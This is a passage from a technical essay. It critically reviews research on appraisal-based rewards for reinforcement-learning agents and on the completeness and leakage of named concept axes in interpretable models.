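| Coping potential | share of threats outside the agent's view |
| Anticipation | how well a small network predicted the latest reward |

Motivational relevance, for example, is 1 − (d − 1) / (2(w − 1)), where d is the number of horizontal and vertical squares between the agent and the goal, counting the goal's own square, and w is the width of the grid in squares. An agent nine squares from the goal in a grid nine squares wide scores 0.5.

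The formulas lose distinctions that the theory depends on. The cancelled flight was highly relevant to the passenger's goal of getting to her interview, and badly incongruent with it. In the grid world, relevance and congruence both rise as the agent nears the goal, so they can't represent an important setback. The agent can also raise its coping potential by turning away from a threat, which in a person would look more like denial than coping.

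### Appraisals in the reward

Prasad adds the appraisals to the reward as a weighted sum. Leaving out some terms that don't involve appraisals, the agent learns from

r′ = r − Σᵢ [aᵢ(1 − ζᵢ) + bᵢζᵢ]

where r is the reward from the environment and ζᵢ is the value of appraisal i, between 0 and 1. The weight aᵢ sets the penalty for a low value and bᵢ the penalty for a high one. Penalising low coping potential produces the "anxious" agent, and penalising high coping potential produces the "manic" one.

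In the main test of anxiety, the agent chooses between a valuable goal behind a corridor lined with lava and a goal worth 15% as much with an open path to it. An ordinary agent chose the risky goal 73% of the time. As the penalty rose through four levels, that share fell to 43%, 20%, 10% and zero, although the agents could still solve the task.

Any large penalty might have made the agent avoid risk, so Prasad also ran agents whose penalty was just as large but no longer tracked the threats. One version shuffled the appraisals between situations, another replaced them with random numbers, and a third applied the penalty to a different appraisal. Agents with the real appraisal avoided the risky route every time, while those in the control versions avoided it between 0% and 20% of the time, so the effect depended on what the axis measured. Still, an agent that loses reward whenever it sees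 lava will learn to keep away from it, and Prasad treats such effects only as a check that the penalty works as intended.

The study offers less support for appraisals in general. Five of its seven simulated disorders have no appraisal in the reward. "Depression" is a penalty for each step forward, and "addiction" is a bonus for standing on a certain tile. Prasad reproduced both in a three-dimensional world using an agent with no appraisals. Anxiety, which does depend on an appraisal, had no visible effect there because even the ordinary agent always avoided the threat. The study also provides no evidence that appraisals improve performance. In the two grid worlds where Prasad compared the agents directly, the ordinary agent and the one whose critic received the appraisals both solved the task in every run.

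One failed experiment shows how a name can mislead a designer. Prasad first tried to produce compulsive checking by penalising low certainty, since a person who can't bear doubt might keep checking the stove. The agent checked less, because its "certainty" measured how strongly it favoured one action, and the penalty taught it to be decisive. Prasad then replaced the penalty with a bonus for returning to a checkpoint, halving the bonus with each visit, and the agent began to check.

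### A search for useful signals

Prasad picked the appraisals before training. The case for those dimensions would be stronger if a search not guided by a theory of emotion found useful signals that resembled appraisals. *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Sequeira, Melo and Paiva, 2016) describes such a search.

The reward an agent learns from can differ from the measure its designers use to judge it. For example, an agent that sees only part of its world may catch more prey if it also gets a small reward for entering places it hasn't visited. Sequeira and colleagues judged their agents by how much prey they caught and used a search to find the reward that produced the best hunters.

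The researchers used genetic programming, which evolves formulas by trial and error. Each agent in the first generation had a random reward formula, built from ingredients such as the number of visits to a state, the estimated value of an action or the distance to an estimated goal. The agents learned to forage in small grid worlds with various difficulties, such as prey whose value changed with the season. After each generation, the program kept the fittest agents and altered the formulas of the rest by exchanging pieces between formulas or making random changes. Once the search had settled, the researchers distilled five signals from the best formulas.

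| Signal | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Fitness | the external reward for taking an action in a state |
| Value | the long-term value of the action |
| Advantage | how good the action is compared with the best one available |
| Predictability | the probability of reaching a given next state after the action |
| Novelty | how new a state is, with the sign reversed, so familiar states score higher |

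To see whether the signals were useful elsewhere, the researchers built larger, more complex worlds based on the game Pac-Man. They defined each reward as a weighted sum of the five signals, instead of evolving formulas, and sampled many sets of weights to find good ones. The resulting agents did better than agents that learned from the external reward alone.

Sequeira and colleagues compared the signals with psychology only after that, using five major dimensions from a review by Phoebe Ellsworth and Klaus Scherer: novelty, intrinsic pleasantness, motivational bases, power and coping, and social dimensions. They concluded that the signals have properties that correspond to the way people evaluate events, and that appraisal may provide information an agent's perceptions lack.

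### Appraisals or ordinary learning signals?

The search could find only signals that its inputs allowed. The researchers supplied action values and visit counts, and two of the five resulting signals were value and a measure of familiarity. The search could have discarded both, so the fact that it kept them is evidence that they help. The result doesn't show whether inputs that nobody supplied, such as whether an action can be undone, would also help.

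The Pac-Man test also somewhat favoured the five signals. One of them already estimates the external reward, so the researchers could search for weights that kept that signal and added whatever else helped. A fairer comparison would use a reward made of five other signals, with weights tuned the same way. The test does show that the same signals can be useful in quite different worlds, though the researchers had to find new weights for them.

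The comparison with psychology is the weakest step. In *Emotion-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2011), the same team had already turned four dimensions from appraisal theory into reward features by hand and optimised the weights, a design that Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2014) developed further. Researchers who know appraisal theory that well will probably find some resemblance between five broad signals and five broad dimensions. They could have asked other psychologists to match the signals and a few decoys to the dimensions, without saying where any of them came from. None of the five signals concerns what others want or approve of, which is what the social dimension covers.

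The signals are also familiar in reinforcement learning. Value and advantage are textbook quantities, and researchers commonly use visit counts to encourage exploration. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, had already used genetic programming to find rewards that improve learning, without describing them as emotions. Broekens, Jacobs and Jonker (2015), in *A reinforcement learning model of joy, distress, hope and fear*, instead give emotional names to ordinary learning quantities. They propose that a positive state value models hope, a negative one models fear, and joy and distress resemble the error signal from which the agent learns. On that reading, almost every agent that learns values has hope and fear, and removing the names would not change how it acts.

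A defender could answer that we should expect the overlap. If animals and programs both have to learn from limited perception, they may need the same few signals, which psychologists call appraisals and engineers call value or novelty. This is plausible, and it would support the claim that agents can use something like appraisals. But an engineer could then find these signals in a reinforcement learning textbook, without consulting a theory of emotion.

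Researchers can also apply named axes after learning. In *A generic self-learning emotional framework for machines*, a neural network trained on an agent's unlabelled experience found eight recurring patterns. Human observers then rated the patterns for pleasure, arousal and dominance, and largely agreed with each other. Their agreement suggests people can recognise evaluations nobody specified in advance, but it doesn't show that the agent acts better because of them.

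### One value for each need

Designers can also keep the dimensions separate when the agent estimates value, instead of combining them in the reward. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of components, the value is too:

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₘQₘ(s, a)

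Here Qᵢ is the expected discounted total of component i after the agent takes action a in state s. The proof uses the fact that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. If a delivery will bring a robot 12 points and battery use will subtract 5, the action is worth 7, whether the robot learns the total directly or learns the two components separately and adds them.

The equation holds only if every Qᵢ is calculated for the same future behaviour. Suppose an agent stands between food and water, each worth 10, and can take only one of them. It can also wait a step, and its discount factor is 0.9. A separate learner for food calculates its values as if the agent will take the food next, so its value for waiting is 9. The learner for water does the same for water, so its value for waiting is also 9. Waiting therefore totals 18, while going straight to either one totals 10.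 The agent waits, and because the totals are the same at the next step, it waits again.

Despite this risk, separate learners can work well. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) put agents in a grid world with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. Each agent had four internal levels, comparable to blood sugar or hydration, which fell steadily and rose when the agent stood near the matching resource. It had to bring each level from 0.5 to 5 and keep it there. The study compared two agents, each with about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. One used a single network and a combined reward. The other had four networks, each rewarded for one level, and took the action with the highest total across the four.

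The single learner needed a long early period of random moves to do well. The modular agent matched or beat the best single learners with almost no random moves. The researchers suggest that when one network determines the agent's move, it takes the agent to places the other three would not have led it to, and those three learn from what happens there.

Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one of the levels at 20, far above anything the agents had experienced. The modular agent kept the other three near their targets, but the single learner lost control of them and did not clearly recover. The fuller study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), again found that modular agents coped better with changing environments and kept working well as the number of needs grew.

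The reward formulas may explain part of the 2022 result. If dᵢ is the distance of level i from its target, each modular network is rewarded for reducing its own dᵢ², while the single learner is rewarded for reducing √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴). A level fixed at 20 is 15 away from its target and adds 50,625 under the root. If another level is 1 away and the rest are on target, reducing that distance to 0.9 increases the modular agent's reward by 0.19 and the single learner's by less than 0.001. The single learner therefore gets almost no reward for correcting its other levels. Dulberg and colleagues changed the reward along with the architecture, so a single learner trained on the sum of the squares would have better isolated the architecture's effect.

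Neither benefit depends on naming the needs. All four have the same target and starting level, and calling the first one "hunger" would change nothing. The designers did choose to divide the reward by resource, with one network for each. To test whether that division matters, they could give each network an arbitrary blend of all four needs. If those agents did equally well, the benefit would come from having several values, regardless of what each one stood for.

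### Names as a diagnostic tool

Names are more useful to the person repairing the agent. MacGlashan and colleagues adapted soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, into SAC-D, which learns a value for each component of the reward under a single shared policy. In a simulated moon landing, for example, it separately predicts how much reward will come from landing, crashing and using fuel.

They also measure each component's influence, roughly how much the agent's choice of action would change without it. A component can have a high value and almost no influence. For example, if a robot will earn ten points for staying upright whichever way it turns, those points can't affect which way it turns. In one run of a walking robot, the reward for moving forward had the most influence until the robot came close to falling into a pit, when the penalty for falling became more influential.

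The researchers found three faults with these measures. In the moon landing, the predicted landing reward stayed flat after touchdown even as the reward drew nearer. The simulator waited many steps before giving the reward, and the agent's observations did not change during the wait, so it could not predict how many steps remained. Adding a timer to the observations improved the prediction.

The agent also sometimes predicted a positive reward from crashing, although crashing can only lose points. The researchers forced that prediction to stay negative, which made it easier to interpret but did not improve the landings.

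The third fault was that the walking robot often stood still early in training because the penalty for falling influenced its choices too strongly. The researchers cut the penalty's weight to a hundredth of its full value and then raised it gradually, and the robot made more progress early on.

The extra predictions made learning harder, and the first version of SAC-D performed worse than the original algorithm. After two technical corrections, it performed slightly better on average across eight environments. MacGlashan and colleagues chose well-understood tasks in which the agents would eventually have learned good behaviour anyway, so their examples show how a designer can find faults faster, not that named components produce better agents. They also warn that the predictions describe only the current policy, so a designer who changes the weights and retrains the agent can't rely on the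 old values.

Someone could have corrected the sign of the crash prediction just by reading the reward code, but recognising that the robot stood still to avoid falling took some understanding of what the components meant. "Landing", "falling" and "forward progress" are names for parts of a task, and no theory of emotion suggested them. SAC-D is therefore evidence for predefined axes, but not for the dimensions in premise 1.

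### Language agents with an explicit state

Some designers give an agent a small emotional state alongside its detailed reasoning. *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* (Hoey and MacKinnon, 2019) describes BayesAct, a model in which agents represent people and actions in a low-dimensional space of sentiments that members of a culture share. When the situation is hard to predict, an agent relies more on these sentiments and less on working out the consequences. Hoey and MacKinnon argue that fully modelling other people quickly becomes intractable, and that simpler models are easier to interpret.

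Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, applies a similar idea to a chatbot. A small program outside the language model keeps three numbers, for valence, arousal and dominance, and describes them to the model before each reply. If a is the current state and â is the sentiment of the latest exchange, the program updates a velocity u and then the state:

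u ← μu + (1 − μ)(â − a)

a ← a + u

The momentum μ determines how strongly the state keeps moving in its old direction. Subaharan ran the same 25-turn conversation five times under each of four conditions. The conversation became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. Subaharan counted a run as recovered if valence rose above zero after its lowest point.

The agent recovered in all five runs both without momentum and with μ = 0.8. With μ = 0.95, it never recovered, because the state was still too negative when the conversation ended. A control agent that kept no state between turns also never recovered, but its valence stayed near zero throughout, so it had little to recover from.

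Subaharan attributes the recovery to a state that persists over time, but the formulas suggest another explanation. When μ is zero, the update reduces to a ← â, so the state is just the latest sentiment reading, and the agent has no more memory than the control. Unlike the control's language model, however, the agent's receives that reading, which may be enough to shift the tone of the next reply and so the next reading.

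The three axes also have little independent basis, since they all summarise the sentiment of the same words. Valence is the score from a standard sentiment word list, arousal is the strength of the sentiment, and dominance is the difference between its positive and negative parts. Subaharan analyses only valence. The experiment measures recovery in a number the program stores, so it shows that the update rule controls that number. It does not test whether users would find the chatbot more consistent or whether three axes work better than one.

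Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, give a simulated household agent seven values instead of emotions. To adapt the ten basic human values in Shalom Schwartz's theory to an agent that lives alone, they dropped power, tradition and universalism, split security into bodily wellness and a tidy home, merged benevolence with conformity as "stewardship", and replaced self-direction with a new value, "enrichment". Even with a well-studied list, the designers had to decide which distinctions mattered in this setting.

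The agent, ValuePlanner, has no external task. A set of weights describes its persona, for example one that cares mostly about pleasure or mostly about upkeep, and its aim is to maximise

Σₜ w · ΔVₜ

where w holds the seven weights and ΔVₜ is the change in the seven values at step t. A language model proposes goals, such as a filled cup, and a critic, also run by a language model, challenges them. A conventional planning program then works out the actions. If it finds no plan, the agent knows it can't reach the goal from its current state.

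Across ten scenarios, ValuePlanner achieved an average value gain of 17.08, compared with 11.91 for the best of four other agents. It also used a wider variety of actions. Zhang and colleagues gave all four other agents the same descriptions of the seven values, so the values can't explain the difference. Much of it seems to come from the critic, since ValuePlanner scored 12.42 without any rounds of criticism and 17.08 with four.

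ValuePlanner's behaviour didn't reflect its assigned persona any better than the other agents' behaviour did. When a language model inferred each agent's priorities from its actions, the agreement with the assigned weights was 0.80 for ValuePlanner and between 0.75 and 0.81 for the others. The model scored behaviour on the same seven values the agents were trying to increase. Comparisons by 13 human participants agreed closely with the model's scores, but the participants also had to judge behaviour on those seven values, along with an overall preference. To find out what the values contribute, the researchers would need an agent with the same critic and planner but no list of values, and judges who could prefer that agent's day at home for reasons the list leaves out.

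## Completeness: whether a list of named axes covers what matters

Premise 2 is that a short list of axes covers what matters. Researchers can test this only if they can measure what a decision requires without relying on the list. The judges of the household agent had no such measure.

### Measuring what is missing

Completeness, in the notation introduced earlier, means that the input adds nothing about the right answer for someone who knows the true value of every axis:

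I(Y; X | C) = 0

The definition uses true values, so a better danger detector can't repair an incomplete list.

We can calculate the gap for the robot from the first section, whose four situations are equally likely. When there is danger, the robot must stop, so no uncertainty about the right action remains. Otherwise, the right action depends entirely on the bystander, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The danger axis therefore leaves an average of ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 bit unresolved. The camera and microphone would resolve all of it, so I(Y; X | C) is 0.5 bit. A robot that knows only the true danger label can be right every time there is danger and half the time there isn't, so its best possible accuracy is 75%. With both factors, it can reach 100%.

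A robot that always stopped would also be right 75% of the time, because three of the four rows call for stopping. The danger axis therefore doesn't improve the best achievable accuracy, even though it removes about 0.31 of the 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the right action. It identifies the cases in which stopping is certainly right, but accuracy measures only how often the robot is right.

Verghese and colleagues use a slightly different definition, under which a list is incomplete whenever H(Y | C) is above zero, meaning that some uncertainty about Y remains once C is known. The two definitions agree for the robot but differ when the right answer is partly random. If a supervisor tosses a coin to decide whether the robot should stop, no sensor could predict the result, so the list is incomplete under their definition but not under the first.

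With camera images, researchers can only estimate these quantities. A common substitute is the completeness score that Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed for concepts found inside a trained network:

score = (best accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (the network's accuracy − chance)

A score of 0 means the concepts do no better than random guessing, and a score of 1 means they recover all of the network's accuracy. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) simplifies the first term for a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no decision, and its formula also gives 75% for the robot. If random guessing is right 50% of the time and the robot's network is always right, the danger axis scores (75 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.5.

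The score measures accuracy rather than information, and it compares the concepts with one network, not with everything in the input. Suppose the robot's network never learned to detect upset bystanders and is right only 75% of the time. The danger axis then scores 1, although it still lacks the same half bit of information. A high score can therefore result from either a good list or a poor network.

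Yeh and colleagues also show that omitting a single axis can reduce a list's score to 0, however long the list is. If a lamp has several switches, each of which reverses it, someone who knows the position of every switch but one can only guess whether the lamp is on. Designers therefore can't assume that a list with 90% of the relevant axes gives them 90% of what they need.

### Why lists fall short

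Labelling takes a lot of work. The standard collection of bird photographs has 11,788 images and 312 attributes, which makes about 3.7 million labels for one narrow task. An agent's designers also have to keep adding labels, because an agent that learns to behave differently reaches situations that nobody has labelled.

A complete list can also become incomplete when needs or surroundings change. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of a list of animal attributes that omits "scales", which may work well until someone wants to identify reptiles. Similarly, the robot's danger axis is complete in a warehouse where no bystander is ever upset, but if its owners move the same robot to a hospital, the axis may miss half a bit of information. A test of completeness therefore covers only the decisions and situations that the testers included.

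More labels and more foresight would reduce both problems. They wouldn't help if some useful distinctions have no human name.

### Concepts from AlphaZero

The best attempt to find such distinctions comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that human players lack.

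They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, so for each position the researchers could compare the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected. They then looked for the simplest direction v that separated them:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity t moves into the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same point in a rejected one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, favours directions that involve few internal units. For some concepts the inequality is reversed, because AlphaZero is avoiding something. The researchers focused on positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero chose different moves, since these were likely to involve ideas it had learned late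 in training.

To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished program's moves in positions exemplifying the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. The early version improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fewer than one in 40 candidate concepts passed this stage.

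The novelty test used the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from the same number of patterns in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Because the test compares the games played rather than the concepts players know, an idea that grandmasters understand but seldom play could pass it.

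Four grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, planning to retreat it to that same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. Another puzzle for the same concept depended on advancing the pawn in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting an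 opponent's weaknesses while improving one's own pieces, which would fit many chess plans. They concede that it may not be clear what the puzzles have in common. Even so, the grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the study's earlier version, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. It also reports that one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before a lesson on a concept that involved valuing space on the board above material, but missed the corresponding move afterwards.

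Across all four players, the share of puzzles solved rose from 25% to 47%. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Given how much the changes varied across the 13 concepts, it should be at least 0.3, though the average gain is still more than twice that figure. A larger problem is that no comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero solutions, so the players may only have learned to look for strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think players this strong already look for such moves. They call the result a proof of concept.

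The extraction matters more for premise 2 than the lessons do, because the researchers found directions that helped a weaker network play better and that they couldn't adequately describe in words. Nobody could have listed these before training. People could name them now, as chess players have always named new ideas, but only after the network had learned them. The study doesn't show how much information a good list of human chess concepts would lack, because the researchers never tried to choose AlphaZero's moves using such a list.

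### Choosing axes by the decisions they affect

If designers can afford only a few axes, they should choose the ones that change what the agent ought to do. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* turns this into a procedure. For any two states, it finds the action whose value differs most between them:

D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

An axis is worth having if it separates states that have a large distance D between them. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one, and then the task ends. When there is no danger, changing the bystander from calm to upset swaps the values of the two actions, so D is 1. When there is danger, the bystander's mood makes no difference, so D is 0. Unlike a count of missing bits, D is larger when confusing two states loses more reward.

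Let ε be the largest distance between any two states that share the same values on every chosen axis. The best policy that uses only these axes then falls short of the best policy overall by at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount. This is a real guarantee but usually a weak one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, an agent can collect at most 100 in total, and the bound rules nothing out unless ε is below 0.005.

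In practice the method did better than the bound suggests. The researchers gave it a bank of candidate concepts for each of five tasks, including balancing a pole, playing Pong and dosing insulin for a simulated patient, and had it keep a quarter of the concepts. When the agent could read the concepts perfectly, the method beat three simpler selection rules on every task but Pong. Its advantage over the best of them ranged from 5% in a boxing game to 159% in pole balancing. On the bird photographs, it chose the same 112 attributes people had picked by hand from the 312. A simple rule that picks the attributes that vary most also chose them, so the bird result is only weak evidence for the method's particular merit.

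A good selection of axes isn't enough if the agent reads them inaccurately. In pole balancing, three concepts read with 95% accuracy gave a score of 77 out of 100. With only two concepts the score never exceeded 38, and with 85% accuracy it never exceeded 43.

Finding the best subset is also computationally hard in the worst case, and the method needs estimates of action values before it can start. But its main limit is that it can select only from its bank of candidate concepts. Most of the candidates were thresholds on quantities such as position and speed, which together described almost everything relevant in these small tasks. The robot's designers never thought of upset bystanders, so that concept wouldn't be in their bank and couldn't be selected. They could still use D to look for the missing concept by finding situations with the same danger level but very different action values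 and examining what distinguishes them.

### Letting a model propose the axes

A search of the model itself might find the missing concepts. Yeh and colleagues search for directions in a network's activity that recover its decisions and respond to similar-looking pieces of input. They tested the search on artificial images containing up to 15 kinds of shape, only five of which affected the answer. People identified all five from examples of what the search had found. In a network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, four discovered concepts had a completeness score of 0.97. Two responded to negative language and two mostly to positive language. This short list was enough for a decision that was little more than a judgement of valence.

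A complete set of concepts may include some that people can't name. Yeh and colleagues note that if discovered concepts score highly but make no sense to people, the network may be relying on things that are hard to explain. Schut and colleagues encountered the same problem in chess.

Other systems avoid this by asking a language model to propose concepts that already have names. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that these systems still tend to be less accurate than unrestricted networks, which implies that their lists lack information present in the input. The systems also need concepts that can be put into words and a language model that knows the specialised field. A language model might well suggest "upset bystander" to the robot's designers, but it would be less likely to suggest whatever connects AlphaZero's bishop retreat with its pawn advance.

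### Adding an unnamed channel

A residual channel lets the agent use the missing information without anyone naming it. If Z is what the channel carries, it does the job when

I(Y; Z | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

For the robot, the channel has to supply the missing half bit, which it could do by encoding whether a bystander is upset.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) tested how much accuracy unnamed variables can recover when the list of named attributes is incomplete. The task was to identify 50 kinds of animal in photographs, with the list cut from 85 attributes to nine. A simple classifier given the true values of the nine attributes identified 76.2% of the animals. Two models that had to predict the attributes and decide from those alone reached about 68%. Adding 20 unnamed variables raised accuracy to 91.8%, close to the 92.5% of an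 unrestricted network. With all 85 attributes, the unnamed variables made little difference.

An ordinary residual channel stays fixed when a person corrects a named axis, even if the correction should change what the channel carries. Marcou and colleagues' version treats the named and unnamed variables as uncertain quantities that can vary together. The model estimates their means and covariances for each input. When someone changes the named scores from μ_c to z_c, the expected values of the unnamed ones become

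μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c)

where Σ_cc holds the covariances among the named scores and Σ_rc those between unnamed and named ones. With one variable of each kind, a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6, raising the named score by 2 raises the unnamed one by 1.2. If the covariance is zero, the correction leaves the channel alone. That would be right for the robot, since danger reveals nothing about a bystander's mood.

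The update works only if the model learns useful covariances, and Marcou and colleagues warn that it may not. The number of covariances also grows with the square of the number of variables. A large number of unnamed variables can make the named axes irrelevant. With 500 unnamed variables, correcting the named ones hardly affected accuracy unless training had also penalised errors made after corrections. Verghese and colleagues also found that corrections tend to do more harm when the list is less complete.

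A residual channel doesn't make the list more complete. I(Y; X | C) depends on the task and the named axes, so for the robot it is still half a bit after the designers add the channel. The robot makes better decisions because it no longer relies on the list alone, but premise 2 is still false for it.

### Is a partial list good enough?

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that "partial explanations are useful explanations". Experts often explain their decisions only partly. When the list is incomplete, a model restricted to the named concepts is less accurate than one with a residual channel, and its decisions are no better explained. This is a good argument against forcing every decision through an incomplete list.

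It is less persuasive as a defence of the list. Suppose the robot has a residual channel and always acts correctly. One stop in three happens when there is no danger, and an operator who checks the danger axis can see that something else caused it. When there is both danger and an upset bystander, the danger axis is high and seems to explain the stop completely. But if the operator removes the danger, the robot still won't move, because the bystander is still upset. A partial explanation is most useful when people know which decisions it covers, and they can't learn that from the list alone.

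Designers can also use a list of axes for a narrower purpose. An alarm that should sound only when there is danger needs only an accurate danger axis, so the list is complete for that decision. Several such axes, each used for one limited task, could be useful even if together they miss much of what matters. But the case for predefined axes concerns the agent's whole evaluative state, which has to serve every choice the agent makes, including those its designers did not anticipate.

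## Leakage: when an axis carries more than its name says

A residual channel carries the information that a short list of named axes leaves out. If an agent has no such channel, training may put that information into the named axes. Premise 3, that each axis still means what it was named for after training, would then be false. The usual test of whether an axis predicts its concept won't detect this.

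### A danger axis that also tracks the bystander

Suppose the robot from the first section has a single axis, danger, and gives these readings after training:

| Situation | Danger axis | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| All calm | 0.10 | continue |
| Only the bystander is upset | 0.40 | stop |
| Danger, whatever the bystander's mood | 0.90 | stop |

The designers test the axis by treating any reading above 0.5 as danger, and it is right every time. But the decision head can use a different threshold. If it stops the robot whenever the reading is above 0.25, the robot acts correctly in all four situations, whereas a robot that detects only danger can be correct in at most 75% of them. The extra accuracy comes from the difference between readings of 0.10 and 0.40, which has nothing to do with danger. If an operator sees 0.40, finds no danger and resets the axis to 0, the robot will continue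 past an upset person.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers, so training may encode signs of spread in the tumour-grade axis. A clinician who corrects the grade could then change the recommendation in a way unrelated to grade.

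### Two kinds of leakage

To define leakage, researchers compare an axis with the true value of its concept. Let Ĉᵢ be the reading on axis i, Cᵢ the true value of its concept and Y the correct answer. An axis has task leakage if it carries more information about the answer than its concept does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

It has inter-concept leakage if it carries more information about some other concept than its own concept does:

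I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

The comparison accounts for concepts that are correlated in the world. If birds with black wings usually have black tails, an accurate wing axis also carries information about tails, and this doesn't count as leakage.

For the robot, the true danger label removes 0.31 of the 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the right action. The danger axis removes all 0.81, so it leaks half a bit about the task. If the designers add an axis for upset bystanders without changing the danger axis, the danger axis carries half a bit about the bystander's mood, while a true danger label would carry none because danger and mood are independent. The danger axis carries this information because readings of 0.10 and 0.40 reveal the bystander's mood, though a reading of 0.90 doesn't.

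*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that well-controlled task leakage can be useful when the list of concepts is incomplete, but that leakage between concepts is always undesirable. In the robot example, the leak makes up for a gap in the list as long as the bystander has no axis. Once a bystander axis is added, the leak only makes the danger axis harder to interpret.

### Why joint training encourages it

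Joint training minimises the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts. A clean danger axis would read 0.10 whether or not the bystander is upset, but the leaky one reads 0.40 when the bystander is upset. When there is no danger, the usual logarithmic penalty for a reading of ĉ is −ln(1 − ĉ), so the higher reading raises the penalty from 0.11 to 0.51. That situation occurs a quarter of the time, so the average penalty rises by about 0.10.

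The leak reduces the loss on the answer by more than that. With a clean axis, the head can only guess when there is no danger, which gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, half of the time, for an average of 0.35. A head that can distinguish 0.10 from 0.40 avoids nearly all of this loss. Training therefore favours the leak unless λ is above about 3.4.

A larger λ may only make the leak smaller, because the head can still use a smaller gap by responding to it more sharply. Raising the reading from 0.10 to 0.15 adds a seventh as much penalty, so λ would have to be about 24 to discourage it.

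Parisini and colleagues trained models on almost the same problem, in which the answer is yes if either of two concepts is present. With λ at 1, the readings for one concept also varied with the other concept and with the answer. With λ at 0.01, the readings were distributed more like the answer than like the concept. Both concepts had labels, so leakage can occur even when the list of concepts is complete. The causes that Parisini and colleagues name include weak concept supervision, missing concepts, concept representations that can hold too much information, and a decision head whose form doesn't suit the task.

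### The first findings

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) exposed the problem in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, a year after Koh and colleagues published their bottleneck models. They retrained the knee x-ray model with only one of its ten clinical concepts at a time and compared each version with an oracle, a model that received only the true value of that concept.

With a single concept, the oracle's error in the predicted grade ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models' error was only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 that joint training achieved with all ten concepts. A model that used its one concept as intended could hardly have beaten the oracle by so much. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that "there is no concept bottleneck" in these models. Independently trained models stayed much closer to the oracle, and they suggested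 that independent training might be the only method that works as intended.

Leakage can occur even when the encoder is trained before it has any contact with the task, so joint training is not the whole cause. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and their two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and could not help with the task. They trained the encoder on the concepts alone, then trained a head on its scores. The head was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

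The scores leak information because they are continuous. A network's score for "is a four" depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, so it varies even among images that are clearly not fours. In this experiment, the score was a rough measurement of the whole image. It had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and a model given only that direction correctly judged whether a digit was odd or even 86% of the time.

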